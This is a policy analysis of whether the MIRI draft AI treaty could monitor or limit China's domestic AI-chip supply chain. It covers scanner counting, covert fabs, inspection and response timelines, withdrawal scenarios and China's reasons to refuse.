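Scher and Thiergart judge that building a chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult". It would need experts from a pool of perhaps a few thousand, and Scher and Thiergart think international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to expose it. They also expect that tracking EUV machines would prevent covert production for years, unless another way of making the chips becomes viable.

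SMIC already makes 7 nm chips without EUV, using DUV scanners and multipatterning. None of the three all-domestic paths uses EUV before 2036, so until then tracking EUV machines would reveal none of these chips.

The rest of their argument holds up better, but it is about secret industries, and China is building its toolchain openly, with state money and before any treaty forbids it. Inspectors could easily find Aishengna, SMIC or CXMT. The danger is that a secret programme could later take trained engineers, spare parts or finished memory from this legal industry, which would be much easier than building a whole supply chain in secret.

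Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert fabs infeasible today, but expect them to become feasible as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls. The number of wafers needed falls quickly. At the same yields as before, 10,000 H100e takes only about 800 logic wafers and 6,500 memory wafers. The fab's complexity falls much less, because it needs nearly every type of machine to finish even one wafer. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a covert fab would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied, so the search for data centres would fail first.

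### What the MIRI draft would do

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues mentions China's domestic supply chain in half a sentence, as a caveat to the claim that chip production is easy to monitor. Several of the draft's clauses would still apply to that supply chain.

Inspectors would track AI chips from fabrication of the logic and HBM, through testing and packaging, to installation in a declared facility. Production would stop wherever they couldn't do this. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could also cap yearly AI chip output so that no country built up enough capacity for a quick breakout, meaning a dash to build superintelligence before others can stop it.

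The clause on chipmaking equipment would affect China most. Any sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within one country, would need the consent of both Council members, so Aishengna could not deliver a scanner to SMIC's AI chip lines unless the United States agreed. But the draft leaves equipment for other advanced chips unrestricted among members, and the same scanner can print phone processors. A fab could buy one to make phone processors and later use it for AI chips. To prevent this, the annex defining AI chipmaking equipment, which has not yet been written, would have to cover every scanner capable of 7 nm work.

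The draft also restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI chips. If this restriction took effect before 2029, it could slow all three all-domestic paths at their hardest step, getting Chinese scanners to align well enough for 7 nm. It would be hard to enforce because engineers improve alignment and yields partly by running ordinary production.

A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval, and officials could check people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, fewer than the 32 sites in the Ascend example. Finding one site would prove cheating, but the others could keep running.

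A bigger weakness is that the Council needs consensus to approve an inspection, declare a violation, call for sanctions or order a country to give up hardware. Under the draft, either of the two leading members, China or the United States, could therefore block an inspection of its own site or any agreed response to its own cheating.

The treaty would let a member with credible evidence of a violation act alone, by imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotaging, seizing or destroying AI hardware. The Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues consider this threat central to deterrence. It is less believable against China than against most countries because China has nuclear weapons. The bombing campaigns they cite as precedents hit Iraq and Iran, which had none.

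### From first sign to response

Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but not the response. The MIRI draft sets deadlines for only two of the steps below. The other durations are assumptions, with one set for a country that cooperates and another for a country that stalls at every step but eventually gives in.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Cooperative | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for and receive an explanation | 5 days | 1 week | 1 month |
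| Agree on an inspection | None | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| Enter the site | 24 hours | 1 day | 1 month |
| Inspect and analyse | None | 1 month | 4 months |
| Agree on a response | None | 1 month | 1 year |
| Response takes effect | None | 3 months | 1 year |
| Total | | About 6 months | 3 years |

Three years is not especially pessimistic. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a commission to oversee the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq's failure to cooperate did not lead to a bombing campaign until 1998. North Korea kept its nuclear programme despite the sanctions that followed its 2006 test.

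The history of nuclear inspections is more encouraging about detection. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures. An earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Even so, all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. A chip treaty that inspected only declared fabs would likewise be prone to missing secret ones.

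The next table shows how much time would remain after each possible first sign. Like the earlier dates, it assumes that all output goes into the stock. It also assumes that inspectors notice a fab being equipped a year before it makes its first AI chips.

| First sign | Time until 150,000 H100e | Time until 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports of Chinese scanners, July 2026 | 4.5–10.5 years | 7–13 years |
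| Chinese tools arriving in a fab | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |
| First AI chips | 2.1 years | 4.5 years |
| First 10,000 H100e in use | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |
| Start of training on 150,000 H100e | None | 2.4 years |

A six-month response would be fast enough in every row except the last. A three-year response that started only when the first chips appeared would come about a year after the stock reached the lower mark, but well before it reached 1 million. The other parties would therefore have to start when the tools arrive, before anyone has broken a limit on training or chip ownership.

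Once the chips exist, even taking six months to notice and respond is too slow to prevent any training run above MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because the first all-domestic chips could together exceed that limit within 25 days.

A state that diverted only a tenth of its chip output would need about five years from the first chips to reach 150,000 H100e. That would give everyone else more time to respond, but a smaller diversion would also leave fewer signs, so the response might start much later.

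China's existing fabs, which have ASML scanners, leave a treaty almost no time to respond. On the estimates used earlier, Huawei's stock of chips with Chinese HBM would pass 150,000 H100e in early 2027 and 1 million in late 2028. A three-year process that began in October 2026 would end after both dates, so a treaty would have to require China to declare those chips.

### If China left the treaty

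China could also withdraw. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. A country leaving to build more powerful AI would be unlikely to comply.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. If inspectors lost access, China could use that stock immediately. Domestic fabs would let it replace and expand the stock without foreign suppliers. On the middle path, those fabs would produce 400,000 H100e a year in 2035, so they could add 150,000 in less than five months.

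Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards for this case, including kill switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters and hardware locks that stop a chip from working unless several countries keep renewing its licence. Chinese-made chips would need both safeguards too, so inspectors would need access to the fabs before China left the treaty.

### Which remedies would help

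Counting scanners is the cheapest remedy and gives the earliest warning. Counts could begin before a full treaty existed and would reveal little about how SMIC or CXMT makes its chips. They show the most a country could produce, but not what it makes.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using fab inspections to check that a fab makes only authorised chip designs or stays below a maximum number of chips. It also lists verified shutdowns, which inspectors could confirm with satellite images and electricity data. Confirming that a fab is off is much easier than confirming that its operator reports yield honestly. But a shutdown would also stop production of the phone processors and other chips made in the same fab, so it would be very expensive.

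Caps on chip output have a different problem, because a fab that makes few chips under a treaty can make more as soon as inspectors leave. To keep a country at least three years away from 150,000 H100e, a treaty would have to limit its capacity to no more than about 50,000 H100e a year. Roughly one scanner provides that capacity at the middling rate, or four at the poor rate. China wants 20 scanners in 2027 alone, many of them for memory and other ordinary chips, so it could not accept a limit that low. Limits on HBM production lines and on the packaging of AI chips look more practical, since they would affect fewer other products.

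Lower thresholds would put some projects in violation sooner, and in an emergency the head of the draft's technical body could immediately lower the FLOP and cluster limits for 30 days. But lower thresholds would not make a hidden cluster easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to make inspection harder, because inspectors would have to find smaller sites and watch more people. Tighter limits on declared chips would also increase the advantage of anyone who cheated.

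The best combination is probably to count scanners from the start and keep permanent inspectors at the HBM and packaging lines. This would not catch every diverted chip, but a programme large enough to gather 150,000 H100e would have to evade both checks for years.

### Why China might refuse

Chinese leaders have a strong reason to reject these checks. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC and restricted its supply of HBM, and the domestic toolchain is China's protection against further restrictions. A treaty that gave the United States a veto over sales between two Chinese companies would restore some of the US leverage that the toolchain is supposed to remove.

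Inspectors would also see manufacturing secrets. SMIC's methods for making 7 nm chips on older scanners are very valuable to competitors, and information about its suppliers could help the United States design new sanctions. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists the protection of commercial secrets, industrial competitiveness and sovereignty among the pressures that shaped nuclear negotiations. It predicts that states will accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they consider AI a smaller threat.

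China might also consider the deal unfair. The United States and its allies would enter with far more chips, and a cap on new production would preserve that lead. A treaty that left Chinese scanners uncounted would be hard to defend in Washington, because the United States would be restricting its own companies while China could rebuild its stock unobserved.

But governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and inspected intermediate-range missiles before moving on to the more sensitive long-range ones. China and the United States could likewise start by counting scanners and add fab inspections later. China would get something in return under the MIRI draft, since members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision without facing a hostile response, and American data centres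 and chip production would be subject to the same inspections.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. If that changed only around 2034, China could, on the middle path, already have 150,000 H100e of all-domestic chips when talks began.
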